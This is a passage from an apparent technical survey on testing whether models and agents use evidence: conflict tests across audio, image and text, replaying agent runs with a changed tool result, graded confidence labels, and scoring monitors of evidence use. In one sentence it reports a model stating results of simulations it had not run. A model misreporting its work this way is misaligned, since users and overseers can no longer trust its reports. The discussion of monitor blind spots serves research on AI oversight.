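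Order may also have affected the ALME results, because Billa's prompts put the recording before the transcript. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test with synthetic speech so that either the recording or the text could contain the altered detail. They also tried both orders. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70 percent of the time when the text came last, but 47 to 50 percent when the recording came last. Ultravox favored the text in both orders. Order therefore seems to explain most of Qwen2-Audio's text preference but none of Ultravox's.

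### Crossing image and sound in a grid

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured how much the image and the sound each contribute to the answer. They took two real clips for which the same question has different answers and combined each image with each sound. Suppose one clip has a cello, the other has a trumpet, and the question is "Is there a cello sound?" The score m is log p(yes) − log p(no), as in the test that deleted sounds from mixtures. The scores in this example are invented.

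| Picture | Sound | Correct answer | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | Yes | 3 |
| Cello | Trumpet | No | 1 |
| Trumpet | Cello | Yes | −1 |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | No | −3 |

The effect of the sound is the average change in m when only the sound changes:

½ × [(3 − 1) + (−1 − (−3))] = 2.

The effect of the picture is

½ × [(3 − (−1)) + (1 − (−3))] = 4.

Ma and Lin's Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total effect, here 4 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.67. It should be 0 for a question about sound. This imaginary model gives the answer that matches the picture in both conflicts, but the sound still affects its score. A test that recorded only the model's answers would miss the sound's effect.

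On questions about music videos, the index was 0.50 for HumanOmniV2, a published model, and 0.55 for a related model that Ma and Lin trained. The picture therefore affected answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did. When the second model wrote out its answers to conflicting combinations, only 43 percent followed the sound.

Ma and Lin then trained this model to answer questions about sound according to the sound and questions about pictures according to the picture. On 128 new questions about sound, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Teaching the model to report mismatches left the index about twice as high as training on the full grid did, so a model can learn to recognize a conflict without learning to use the right source.

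### Testing a monitor on conflict items

A monitor can detect that sources conflict without identifying which one the model used. Pan and colleagues built a conflict detector that compares the model's predictions from the image alone with its predictions from the text alone. It works well for their purpose of deciding when to steer the model toward a trusted source. But it doesn't use the run in which the model receives the image and text together, so it cannot determine which one the model relied on.

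A detector that flags every conflict could still score well if the tester adds ordinary items and assumes that the model used the recording in all of them, just as a tool that recognizes edited pages scores well when the negatives are unedited. On the conflict items alone, the detector's AUROC is 0.5. The tester should therefore report the score on conflict items separately and include, for each source, many conflict items in which the model relied on that source.

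Yan and colleagues' white-box probe passed a test of this kind. They trained it on the hidden states of models given three-way conflicts, using equal numbers of cases in which the model preferred each source. On held-out conflicts, the best probe for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified the source the model preferred about 90 percent of the time.

They then used such probes to detect hallucinations on existing benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.99 on one about objects in images and 0.72 to 0.89 on the others. These results are weaker evidence about source use, because the correct answer to every question was "no", so every hallucination was a "yes". A probe that detected only a tendency to answer "yes" could have scored just as well.

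As with the picture of the blue banana, the source the model didn't follow can still be present in its hidden states, where a white-box monitor may mistake it for the one the model followed. When Cho and colleagues disabled the parts of Qwen2-Audio that process the text, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 33 to 82 percent on conflicts about adjectives. The information from the recording had therefore survived even when the model followed the text. They conclude that the text actively suppresses the audio, but the text may only have outweighed it, since disabling the text processing would have the same result in either case.

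Conflict items also differ from most of the inputs a monitor will receive in use. Ma and Lin point out that natural clips rarely contain such conflicts, so they had to create them. When the picture and sound agree, the correct label for the source is often "undetermined", as it is when two pages give the same date.

### Which source ought to win

The task sometimes determines which source a model should trust. A question about a sound should be answered from the recording, and ALME prompts the model to trust the audio. Pan and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis in which the medical image should outweigh the patient's metadata. But the task may resolve only some conflicts. For example, Ma and Lin assign no answer to mismatched clips when a question depends on both picture and sound.

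When the task doesn't specify a source, a fixed ranking such as "images over text" is hard to defend. A clear photo is better evidence of a car's color than a caption, but a caption may be better evidence of where the photo was taken. A model that switches to the text when the photo is badly blurred may be behaving sensibly. The order of the sources, however, is not a reason to trust one over another, and neither is whether a passage appears as text or as a picture of the same text.

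Piao and colleagues designed their sources to be equally reliable and argue that the right response is to report the conflict. Models rarely did so. The highest rate was 60 percent, for Qwen2.5-Omni when all three sources were written or spoken claims, and the other four models reported the conflict on between 1.5 and 13.6 percent of the same items. The researchers used open-ended questions because offering "the sources conflict" as an option would have encouraged models to choose it. Yan and colleagues' three options don't include that response, so their items show which source a model prefers when it has to choose, but not whether it would have reported the conflict. When the task is unspecified, a test set can still record the source that determined the answer as a causal label, but it should not mark the choice of any one source as correct.

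## Replaying an agent's run with a changed tool result

In the conflict tests above, the model receives all its evidence at once, whereas an agent gathers it step by step. In a replay, the tester restores a recorded run to an earlier step and lets the agent continue several times, with and without a change to one tool result. The unchanged continuations show how much the run varies by itself. The earlier study of deleted passages in search agents' runs lacked this control.

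### The procedure

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, and Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, both write a run as a series of actions and observations,

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

where aₜ is the agent's action at step t, such as a tool call, and oₜ is the result it receives. Shah lists five changes that a tester can make at a step: redrawing the agent's action, forcing a particular action, replacing the observation, editing the history, and swapping the model. A test of evidence use replaces the observation.

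1. Restore the tools' data and the agent's conversation to the state just before step t.
2. Execute the agent's own action aₜ again, but give the agent a substitute result o′ₜ.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, with the same settings, k times.
4. Restore the run again and collect k continuations after the original result oₜ.
5. Subtract the share of continuations that reach the original outcome after o′ₜ from the share that reach it after oₜ.

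### A stock lookup that returns 3 instead of 30

Suppose a shop's agent handles an order for 20 lamps. Its instructions are to ship the order if the warehouse has enough lamps and the product has not been recalled, and otherwise to put it on hold. In the recorded run, the agent reads the order, finds 30 lamps in stock, checks the recall list, gets a courier's price and ships. The tester changes one tool result at a time and runs five continuations for each version. The rates below are invented.

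| Step and result | Substitute | Should it ship? | Shipped after original | Shipped after substitute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer's phone number | One digit changed | Yes | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Rightly unaffected |
| 2. Stock: 30 | 3 | No | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Used as it should be |
| 2. Stock: 30 | 28 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Rightly unaffected |
| 3. Recall list: lamp absent | Lamp listed | No | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Wrongly ignored |
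| 4. Courier's price: $14 | $15 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Undecided |

Changing the stock lookup's result to 3 lowers the shipping rate by 80 percentage points, while changing it to 28 has no effect. The change to 28 is the placebo edit, so the agent probably wasn't reacting to just any change in the number.

The courier's price gets no causal label because five continuations per group are too few to interpret a difference this size. If the price had no effect and two of the ten continuations failed to ship by chance, both failures would fall in the substitute group 22 percent of the time (5/10 × 4/9).

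### What ReplayRCA does and what would have to change

*ReplayRCA* tests whether a model can diagnose another agent's failure and correct it with a single action. The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop. To restore a run, the software repeats the recorded actions from the start and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. It then executes the proposed correction in place of the agent's action, and the same agent continues from there five times.

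The score subtracts the success rate of a paired placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same restoration and the agent again continues five times. This corrects for the agent's chance of recovering on its own and for any effect of the restart.

Canale and Soulis also checked whether outcomes were stable by replaying each candidate run from the first point where the agent was about to do something irreversible, such as issue a refund. They kept a failed run only if at most 20 percent of its replays succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80 percent did. This left 103 of the 143 candidates. The 62 failed runs among them succeeded spontaneously in 3.5 percent of replays on average.

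That figure applies only to the point they tested. When they replayed the same failures from random steps, without any correction, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. In one run, the agent recovered in three of five placebo continuations from step 42 but only one of five from step 43, so each step needs its own placebo.

*ReplayRCA* replaces actions, so it does not label evidence use. To adapt it, a tester would have to keep the agent's action, replace the observation, and change the scoring. The existing checker compares the final state with the correct outcome for the original data, so it would fail an agent that rightly put the lamps on hold after reading the changed result, "3".

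The tester would also need a placebo edit, such as changing the result to 28 lamps. The paired placebo restores the original result, so, like the sham edit in the audio study, it cannot measure the effect of an edited result. Another drawback is that the stability check removed 28 percent of the candidates, and inconsistent agents may be the ones whose use of evidence is hardest to monitor.

### Restoring the run

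*ReplayRCA* can restore its runs exactly because its entire environment is a program. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restores the runs of agents that execute commands on a computer by repeating those commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. It compares each observation and a fingerprint of the system's state with the original record, and drops the run at the first mismatch.

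In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the agents but feed them recorded model outputs and tool results up to the chosen step, checking that each request matches the record. On 536 failed runs, this reproduced the failure 80.78 percent of the time, compared with 67.97 percent when the agents started from scratch. Some replays still diverged even though the model was set to pick its most likely word. Shah explains that hosted models can vary at this setting, partly because their calculations depend on how many requests the server is processing together. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can replay exactly.

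Once the agent makes a request that is not in the record, the replay has to use live tools, which may have changed since the original run. A web page may be different, or an email may already have been sent. Luan and colleagues guarantee their reconstruction only if the tester resets, isolates or restores such external data, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark on recovering from errors, notes that a replay can diverge when a command depends on the network, and treats outcomes that depend on the divergence as unverified. To create labels that other researchers can reproduce, the tester needs a private copy of the tools and their data.

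### Studies that replace tool results

Several studies replace tool results without restoring a run midway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 agents altered results from web searches, code and a second model's summaries. In the search test, a language model rewrote the results to include a plausible wrong answer that fitted the surrounding text, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one.

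When a plausible wrong answer appeared in a result, the agents adopted it 68.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.6 percent for an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. On questions the agents usually answered correctly without tools, they adopted the plausible wrong answer 56.4 percent of the time, so the search results often replaced a correct answer the agents could have given from memory. *MemToC* (2026) similarly records a model's answer from memory before showing it a wrong tool result.

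If an agent gives the planted wrong answer, that is strong evidence that it used the altered search results. But agents could search repeatedly, and each question had one fixed wrong answer, so the agent's answer doesn't show which search supplied it. Labeling a single step therefore requires replaying the run.

How an agent receives a result can also affect whether it adopts it. Six models adopted false code results 40.2 percent of the time when a tool returned them and 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Still, labels collected by pasting documents into a prompt may not hold for tool results.

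In three models, simple classifiers almost perfectly distinguished the hidden states after correct code results from those after altered ones (AUROC 0.993 to 1.000). Yet those models adopted only 20 to 55 percent of the results altered by up to a factor of two. This reinforces the earlier warning that a monitor may detect edits instead of use.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, uses software that intercepts the agent's first tool call and changes one argument. An agent that asks for London's weather receives the real result for Manchester, so Gurram does not need to write false results. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent.

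This increase doesn't measure how often agents used the Manchester result, because Gurram's scoring requires the agent to make the correct call at some point. An agent that distrusted the result but never repeated the call is also marked wrong. To measure use, a tester should check whether the answer contains Manchester's values. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the scoring method. Three language models that judged the same runs from descriptions of the tasks put it at only 2.5 points.

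The tester must also confirm that the agent saw the substitute. Many systems cut off long tool outputs or save them to a file that the agent reads in parts. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) therefore records separately what an agent's simulations computed, what appeared in the tool results, and what the agent answered. An agent that never opened the part of the file containing the "3" has not ignored the "3".

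### When the agent checks again

If a replay changes a stock count from 30 to 3, an agent that doubts the new count may repeat the lookup. If the second lookup returns 30, the agent has good reason to discard the 3, and the final outcome is weak evidence of whether it used the first result.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Blindly Trust It* how much later results can matter. They kept the agent's prompt and tools the same and varied only what its searches returned. The table shows the word overlap between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the correct answers on HotpotQA, on a scale from 0 to 100.

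| Search results | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 44.8 |
| First search misleading, later ones correct | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Off-target passages throughout | 4.7 |

A tester who replaced only the first result would find a small effect on the final answers, even though that result may have changed the agent's next search. The lowest score does not prove that the agent used the evidence it retrieved, because an agent that keeps receiving useless passages may run out of steps. GPT-4o, which scored 2.8 with off-target passages, used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps.

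One remedy is to make the tool consistent. In a test with a calculator, Zhang and colleagues stored each false result and returned it again whenever the agent repeated the calculation. Another is to edit the data behind the tool, as Turk did with patients' charts, so that the agent sees the change whenever it reads the edited section. The edit has to cover every related entry.

Editing the data can make the agent's final action a misleading sign of whether it used the lookup. If the shop's database now contains 3 lamps, the shipping tool may refuse to send 20. An agent that ignored the lookup would then put the order on hold because of the refusal, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had used the lookup. Conversely, an agent that used the lookup might search a second warehouse, find 40 lamps and ship the order, so it would appear to have ignored the lookup.

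The tester should therefore label the agent's next action as well as the final outcome, because the agent chooses that action before any other tool can confirm or contradict the substituted result. If the agent tries to ship the lamps after reading "30" but searches another warehouse after reading "3", the result influenced it, even if the lamps are eventually shipped in both runs.

### How later steps blur the label

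Continuing a run from an early step also repeats every later decision, and any of them may turn out differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses an artificial four-step run to demonstrate this problem.

- Steps 1 and 3 have no effect on anything.
- Step 2 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 4 copies the retrieved value 90 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise.

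The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. Both were 1 in the recorded run, so the outcome was 1. If the tester redraws the retrieval and continues the run, the average outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing the irrelevant first step also lowers it to 0.5, because the retrieval then happens again. Measured against the recorded run, the two steps have the same effect.

The paired placebo fixes this by keeping the original step and continuing the run from there. For the first step, the placebo also gives an average of 0.5, so changing that step has an effect of zero. For the retrieval, the placebo gives 0.95, while replacing the retrieved value with 0 gives 0.05, so the effect is 0.9.

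An effect of zero doesn't always mean the tool result had no influence. Mahale also considers continuations that reuse the recorded run's random draws, which removes much of the noise. In the one run in ten where step 4 reverses the retrieved value, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 changes step 4 from 0 to 1, and the outcome stays at 0.5 because the retrieval's influences on the two parts of the outcome cancel out. This is another reason to record the intermediate steps.

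Shah handles the blurring differently, by blaming the latest step that still has a clear effect. In 60 simulated runs of Mahale's example, this rule always picked step 4, whereas Mahale's measure picked the retrieval in 52. Mahale argues that both answers are defensible, because Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure identifies which step made the difference. A monitor of evidence use needs to know which step made the difference.

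### Memory probes with three gates

Replay takes less computation when the tester chooses questions whose answers clearly depend on one piece of evidence. In *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that store notes from long conversations. They wanted to reward an agent for saving useful notes, so they needed to know which notes its later answers depended on.

Ordinary questions were unsuitable because much of the evidence was repeated elsewhere in the conversation. Deleting one piece changed accuracy by only about 3.9 percentage points, while the judge that marked the answers was wrong about 5 percent of the time. To detect such an effect reliably, they estimate that a tester would need about

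(1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.039² ≈ 340

repeats. They instead generated questions, called probes, each tied to one turn of the conversation, the anchor. A probe had to pass three gates:

1. The anchor supports the answer.
2. The model cannot answer from parametric memory alone.
3. The other turns do not support the answer.

In repeat tests with the anchor removed, 98.7 percent of the probes that had passed the gates got wrong answers. A single deletion is therefore usually enough to label such a case, though only for the same model, prompt and settings.

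The gates apply to turns of the conversation, but during training Jia and colleagues delete notes, and several notes may contain the same fact. They therefore give partial credit to a note that the model cited for a correct answer, even if the model still answers correctly without that note.

They can also label many notes without deleting them. In their data, no search ever returned 74.6 percent of the notes to the model, so deleting those notes would have left every prompt identical. These notes certainly had no effect, but they are too easy to be useful negatives for a monitor. The gated probes are likewise easy positives, since the model could not have answered them from memory.

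### Editing the reasoning and comparing answers around a tool call

Some experiments resemble replay with a changed tool result but change something else. A 2025 workshop paper, *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, keeps the tool evidence fixed and edits the agent's written reasoning. It measures whether particular reasoning steps change the probability that the evidence supports the final answer. This can test whether the written reasoning matters, which is important for monitors that read it, but not whether the answer depended on the evidence, because the evidence never changes.

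Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, compare an agent's answers before and after it uses an image tool. The agent writes code to crop or enlarge part of a picture and then examines the new image. The researchers make it commit to an answer a₁ just before the tool call and an answer a₂ after it has reasoned about the result. If r is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, the value of the call is

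Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁).

A positive value means the call was useful, and a negative value means it was misleading. Feng and colleagues use these values to train agents, and rewarding the whole sequence that begins with the call makes sense for training.

However, Δ has two weaknesses as a label for evidence use. The agent gives its second answer after extra reasoning as well as a new image, so it might have corrected itself without the image. Δ is also 0 when the image changes one wrong answer into another, even though the image influenced the answer. Replay could address both weaknesses by restoring the run to the moment the tool returns the crop, substituting a crop with the relevant detail changed, and comparing the answers themselves instead of whether they are correct.

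## Evidence that should shift confidence without changing the answer

Most of the labels described so far depend on whether an answer changes. But good evidence often leaves an answer standing and only makes it less certain. Suppose a factory's maintenance assistant has read a vibration log and is 70 percent confident that a pump is failing. A temperature sensor then reads "normal", which it does for 40 percent of failing pumps and 80 percent of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reading is in each case, is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If the sensor's errors are unrelated to the log's, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

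- odds before the reading: 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33
- odds after the reading: 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.17
- confidence after the reading: 1.17 ÷ (1 + 1.17) = 0.54

The best answer is still "failing", so both the normative label N and the causal label C are 0. A flip test would label the reading unused even if the model took full account of it. The test can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. A model that drops to 0.49 is only 0.05 from the correct value, but its answer changes, so it counts as "wrongly swayed". A model that stays at 0.70 is off by 0.16 but counts as "rightly unaffected".

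A second independent "normal" reading would lower the correct confidence to 0.37 and change the answer. The two readings are equally strong evidence, but a tester who added them one at a time and checked only whether the answer changed would conclude that only the second had an effect.

A graded label instead records how far the evidence should move the model's confidence, or how far it did. Log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), are the most convenient unit because the "normal" reading should lower them by 0.69 from any starting point. The drop in probability varies with the starting point, from 0.70 to 0.54 in one case but only from 0.95 to 0.90 in another.

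### Direction, size and order

Graded labels need at least three scores:

- Direction, which the divergence test described earlier ignores, is the share of edits after which confidence moves the right way.
- Size is the total shift in log-odds divided by the total shift that Bayes' rule requires. A value below 1 means the model underreacts.
- Order is the share of pairs of edits in which the stronger edit moves confidence further in the right direction.

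In this invented example, three models start at 0.70 and receive one contrary reading of varying strength.

| | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 0.5 | Direction | Size | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Model A | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 3 of 3 | 0.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Model B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 3 |

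All three models answer "failing" every time, so a flip test cannot distinguish them. Model B's confidence shifts by the right total amount, but it shifts most in response to the weakest evidence.

Placebo edits are still necessary, because a model whose confidence wobbles at random will move the right way about half the time.

A single summary score can hide the fact that a model updates too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between expected and observed updates, and finds that it rises with model size. A model that always updated a third as much as it should would still have a correlation of 1.

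### Known probabilities and stated reliability

The most certain graded labels come from set-ups with known probabilities. In a classic psychology experiment, people watched chips come out of one of two bags with different mixtures of colors and estimated which bag it was. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted this idea for seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

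(h + 1) ÷ (t + 2),

or 0.67 after seven heads in ten flips. Models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller ones often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give visibly different estimates when the flips arrived one per turn instead of all in one prompt.

These labels assume a particular prior, the probabilities before any evidence. A model with a prior that most coins are fair could reasonably change its confidence more slowly, so the prompt should state the prior.

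Simulated sensors are closer to real evidence, and their labels assume that the model accepts the stated error rates. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built fictional worlds with eight classes of protein and six noisy experiments. The prompt gives the prior and the exact distributions behind each measurement. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the correct probabilities. With reasoning, the three newer ones came close on the simpler version, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. On a version that requires numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results of simulations it had not run, but did well once it could run code. A large error in the size of a confidence shift can therefore mean that a model miscalculated rather than ignored the evidence.

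When nobody knows the true probabilities, a tester can use the model's own. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its prior for a claim and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, then compares the model's updated confidence with the value given by Bayes' rule. This tests whether the model updates consistently with its own beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are correct. A model that wrongly believes that "normal" readings are typical of failing pumps would pass if a normal reading made it more confident that a pump was failing.

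### Human judgments and ordered edits

For evidence such as a witness statement, a tester can ask people to judge its effect. If 70 of 100 reviewers choose an answer without the statement and 54 of another 100 choose it with the statement, the drop might serve as a label for the shift in confidence. This assumes that the reviewers are a good standard, and that the share who choose an answer equals the confidence one person should have. The second assumption fails if every reviewer is 70 percent confident without the statement and 54 percent confident with it, because they would all choose the same answer both times and the share would stay at 100 percent. Reviewers should therefore give probabilities as well as answers.

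With ordered edits, the tester needs to know only which edit is stronger. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) took 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that contradicted it. They blurred the image at six levels and replaced the passage's words at six levels, from none to all. A word replaced at one level stayed replaced at every higher level, so each step could only remove more of the original text.

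The four models tested shifted gradually towards whichever source was less damaged. But equal increases in blur don't always remove equal amounts of evidence. On scanned documents, the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the answer in the image to the one in the passage, while the change was more gradual on photographs.

Barua and colleagues also predicted the size of the shifts. They measured how far the passage alone and the image alone moved the log-odds between the two answers (e_T and e_V), and modeled the log-odds with both present as

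β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀,

where π₀ is the model's preference without either source. They fitted the two weights on cases with at most one damaged source and tested them on new questions with both damaged. The formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variation for three models and 69 percent for Gemma3. Setting both weights to 1, as an ideal observer would if the sources were independent, explained only 48 to 72 percent. The fitted version therefore predicts what the model will do, and only the version with weights of 1 could supply a normative label.

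Numerical answers show partial influence directly. If an image suggests a length of 20 and a caption suggests 30, and errors from the image are typically half as large as errors from the caption, an ideal observer gives the image a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 and answers 22. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared ideal and actual weights in six models. In every model, the actual weight on the image rose with the ideal weight, but the slope ranged from 0.99 for two Qwen models to 0.23 for Phi-4-multimodal.

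### Grading disruptions to the order of frames

In *The Shape of Time*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2026) offer a way to construct ordered edits for video. They shuffle a clip's frames and count the pairs that are in the wrong order. Dividing this count by its maximum, K(K − 1) ÷ 2 for K frames, gives a normalized Kendall tau distance between 0 and 1. Swapping the last two of four frames reverses one of six pairs, for a distance of 0.17, while playing the clip backwards gives 1.

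Shi and colleagues used the shuffled clips to train models, not to validate a monitor. They took eight frames per clip and kept the distance at or below 0.5, so at least half of the 28 frame pairs stayed in order. Training pushed a model's internal representations of the shuffled clips away from those of the original clips. It improved most scores on three tests of temporal understanding, and milder shuffles worked better overall than stronger ones.

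A tester could reuse the procedure, but the distance measures how disordered the frames are, not how much evidence remains for a given answer. Shuffling the frames doesn't matter if the question is whether a cook is stirring. If the question is which of two brief events came first, moving one frame may matter more than scrambling the rest of the clip. For each question, people would need to confirm that the edits are ranked by how much evidence they leave.

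### From Evidence to Belief

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o respond to evidence of different kinds and strengths. It measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model states when asked, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, and the share of repeated answers that match the most common one.

The first part of the study used science, trivia and math questions with the original explanation or one of five altered versions:

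- Conflicting evidence replaces every sentence with a false one.
- Incomplete evidence leaves out about half of the sentences.
- Contradictory evidence adds false sentences to the original.
- Irrelevant evidence belongs to another question.
- Coincidental evidence reaches the right answer by guesswork or bad reasoning.

The original explanation raised confidence on average by all three measures. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions fell from 0.85 to 0.71 with irrelevant evidence, which should have had no effect. Passages from a completely different field had a smaller effect, so an unrelated passage on a similar topic may be a poor placebo.

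Conflicting evidence had no consistent effect on confidence. On math problems, it raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 percent. This rise may not be a move in the wrong direction, because Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. A model that adopted the false solution could be surer of its new answer and less sure of the correct one. Graded labels should therefore track the probability of one fixed answer.

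In the second part, all the evidence contained the correct answer but differed in reliability. Kim and colleagues compared reputable sources with anonymous ones, detailed evidence with general, recent findings with old, and controlled experiments with a witness's observations. Stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement between repeated answers (p = 0.038), but not token probability (p = 0.758). GPT-4o's token probabilities, for example, did not track differences in detail or source credibility. One likely reason is that both versions contain the answer, so the model can copy the same words from either.

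The statistical tests compared dataset averages, not individual questions, so they had few data points and could easily have missed a real effect. The labels give only a direction, and even that is sometimes doubtful. For example, an old experiment may be as good as a recent one if the science has not changed.

### Evidence that changes neither the answer nor the confidence

Confidence can also stay the same when evidence should matter. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a probability of 0.5, but another head should raise the first to 0.60 and the second to only 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call this difference the weight of a belief. They measure it by adding m new tosses and comparing how strongly the final estimate depends on the old proportion of heads (a) and on the new one (S):

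w = m × a ÷ S.

An ideal observer gives 64 old tosses a weight of 64, whether the prompt lists every toss or gives only the totals. Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave the list a weight of 20 to 53 and the totals a weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67.

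Summarizing a list of observations preserves the answer and should also preserve confidence, but it can change how the model responds to what comes next. To test whether a model used the number of observations and not just the proportion, a tester has to add new evidence and measure the response.

### Whether Bayes' rule is a norm for language models

Normative graded labels assume that a model ought to follow Bayes' rule. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, dispute this. They accept that models tuned for truthfulness should have coherent probabilities at any one time, such as 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation. But updating is a response to evidence, which people get by observing the world or learning from others. Language models do not perceive the world, and training on images does not by itself change that. They conclude that Bayes'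 rule does not yet apply to language models as a norm, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for one.

This argument may be too hasty even on its own terms. In it, communication counts as a source of evidence for people, and a document in a prompt is arguably communication.

For a test set, the better reply is that the task can impose the rule. If a prompt states a prior of 0.70 and the sensor's error rates, and asks for the updated probability, 0.54 is correct and 0.70 is wrong. Marking 0.70 wrong doesn't assume that the model is rational, just as marking a calculator's sum wrong doesn't assume that the calculator is. Filbry and colleagues take this approach by fixing the prior, since there is no correct update without one.

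The reply does not apply to ordinary documents that don't state probabilities. For these documents, a label for direction or order is easier to defend than an exact number. Causal graded labels avoid the dispute because they record only how far the confidence moved.

### Which measure of confidence a monitor should predict

The three measures can disagree about the same edit. Kim and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 200 science questions:

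| Measure of confidence | Reputable source | Anonymous or individual source |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Token probability | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A label based on the first row would record that the source's credibility mattered. The other two rows show slight changes in the opposite direction.

The form of the evidence also affects which measure responds. In Li and colleagues' study, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to heads as the next outcome (a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following the evidence fully). The same list hardly changed the model's answer when it was asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses (0.02). When a source reported the probability of heads instead, only the answer about 100 tosses changed.

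Repeated sampling is the weakest choice for this kind of evidence. A model that always gives its best answer will answer "failing" every time, whether it is 70 or 54 percent confident. Even if its answers varied in proportion to its confidence, a tester would need about 140 answers to each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

Token probabilities are more sensitive, but the tester has to choose the words carefully. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking whether a claim is true and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If a model assigns 0.42 to "yes", 0.18 to "no" and the rest to other replies, its confidence is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. This method keeps the claim fixed and removes the effect of evasive replies.

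A monitor should predict the measure that matters to the system's users. If the assistant reports a probability to an engineer, the monitor should predict that stated probability. If the assistant gives only an answer, the log-odds between the possible answers are a better target, because they show when evidence brings the model closer to changing its answer. The dataset should store each measure separately, since averaging them would hide disagreements like Gemini's.

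The label should also not come from the same quantity that the monitor measures. LUMINA, for example, measures shifts in next-token probabilities, so a label based on token probabilities would unfairly favor it. Stated confidence would be a fairer label.

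## Scoring a monitor against labelled cases

A tester needs more than a set of labels to judge whether a monitor is good enough to use. The tester also has to decide which cases count towards the score, keep some of them from the monitor's developers, and work out what the score would mean in ordinary use, where answers that don't depend on the evidence may be rare.

### One test set from start to finish

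Suppose a company wants to test a white-box monitor on one model that answers date questions under the rule "answer only from the page". The monitor receives an answer and a marked fact on the page, and scores how likely it is that the answer did not depend on that fact. The company collects 1,250 questions like the one about the iPhone and runs the model on five versions of each.

| Version | Should the answer change? | Purpose |
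|---|---|---|
| Original page, with 2007 | | Baseline for the answer and the monitor's score |
| No page | | Shows whether the model can give the date unaided |
| Launch year changed to 2004 | Yes | Separates answers that follow the page from answers that ignore it |
| Launch sentence reworded, 2007 kept | No | Placebo edit, which should barely move the monitor's score |
| Phone's price changed | No | Finds answers that an irrelevant fact has swayed |

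In this invented example, the model gives the new date for 900 questions and the old date for 100. The other 250 are undecided because the model gives neither date. The tester should publish all three numbers. The model ignored the page in 10 percent of decided cases, but the share of all cases could be anywhere from 8 to 28 percent, depending on the undecided cases.
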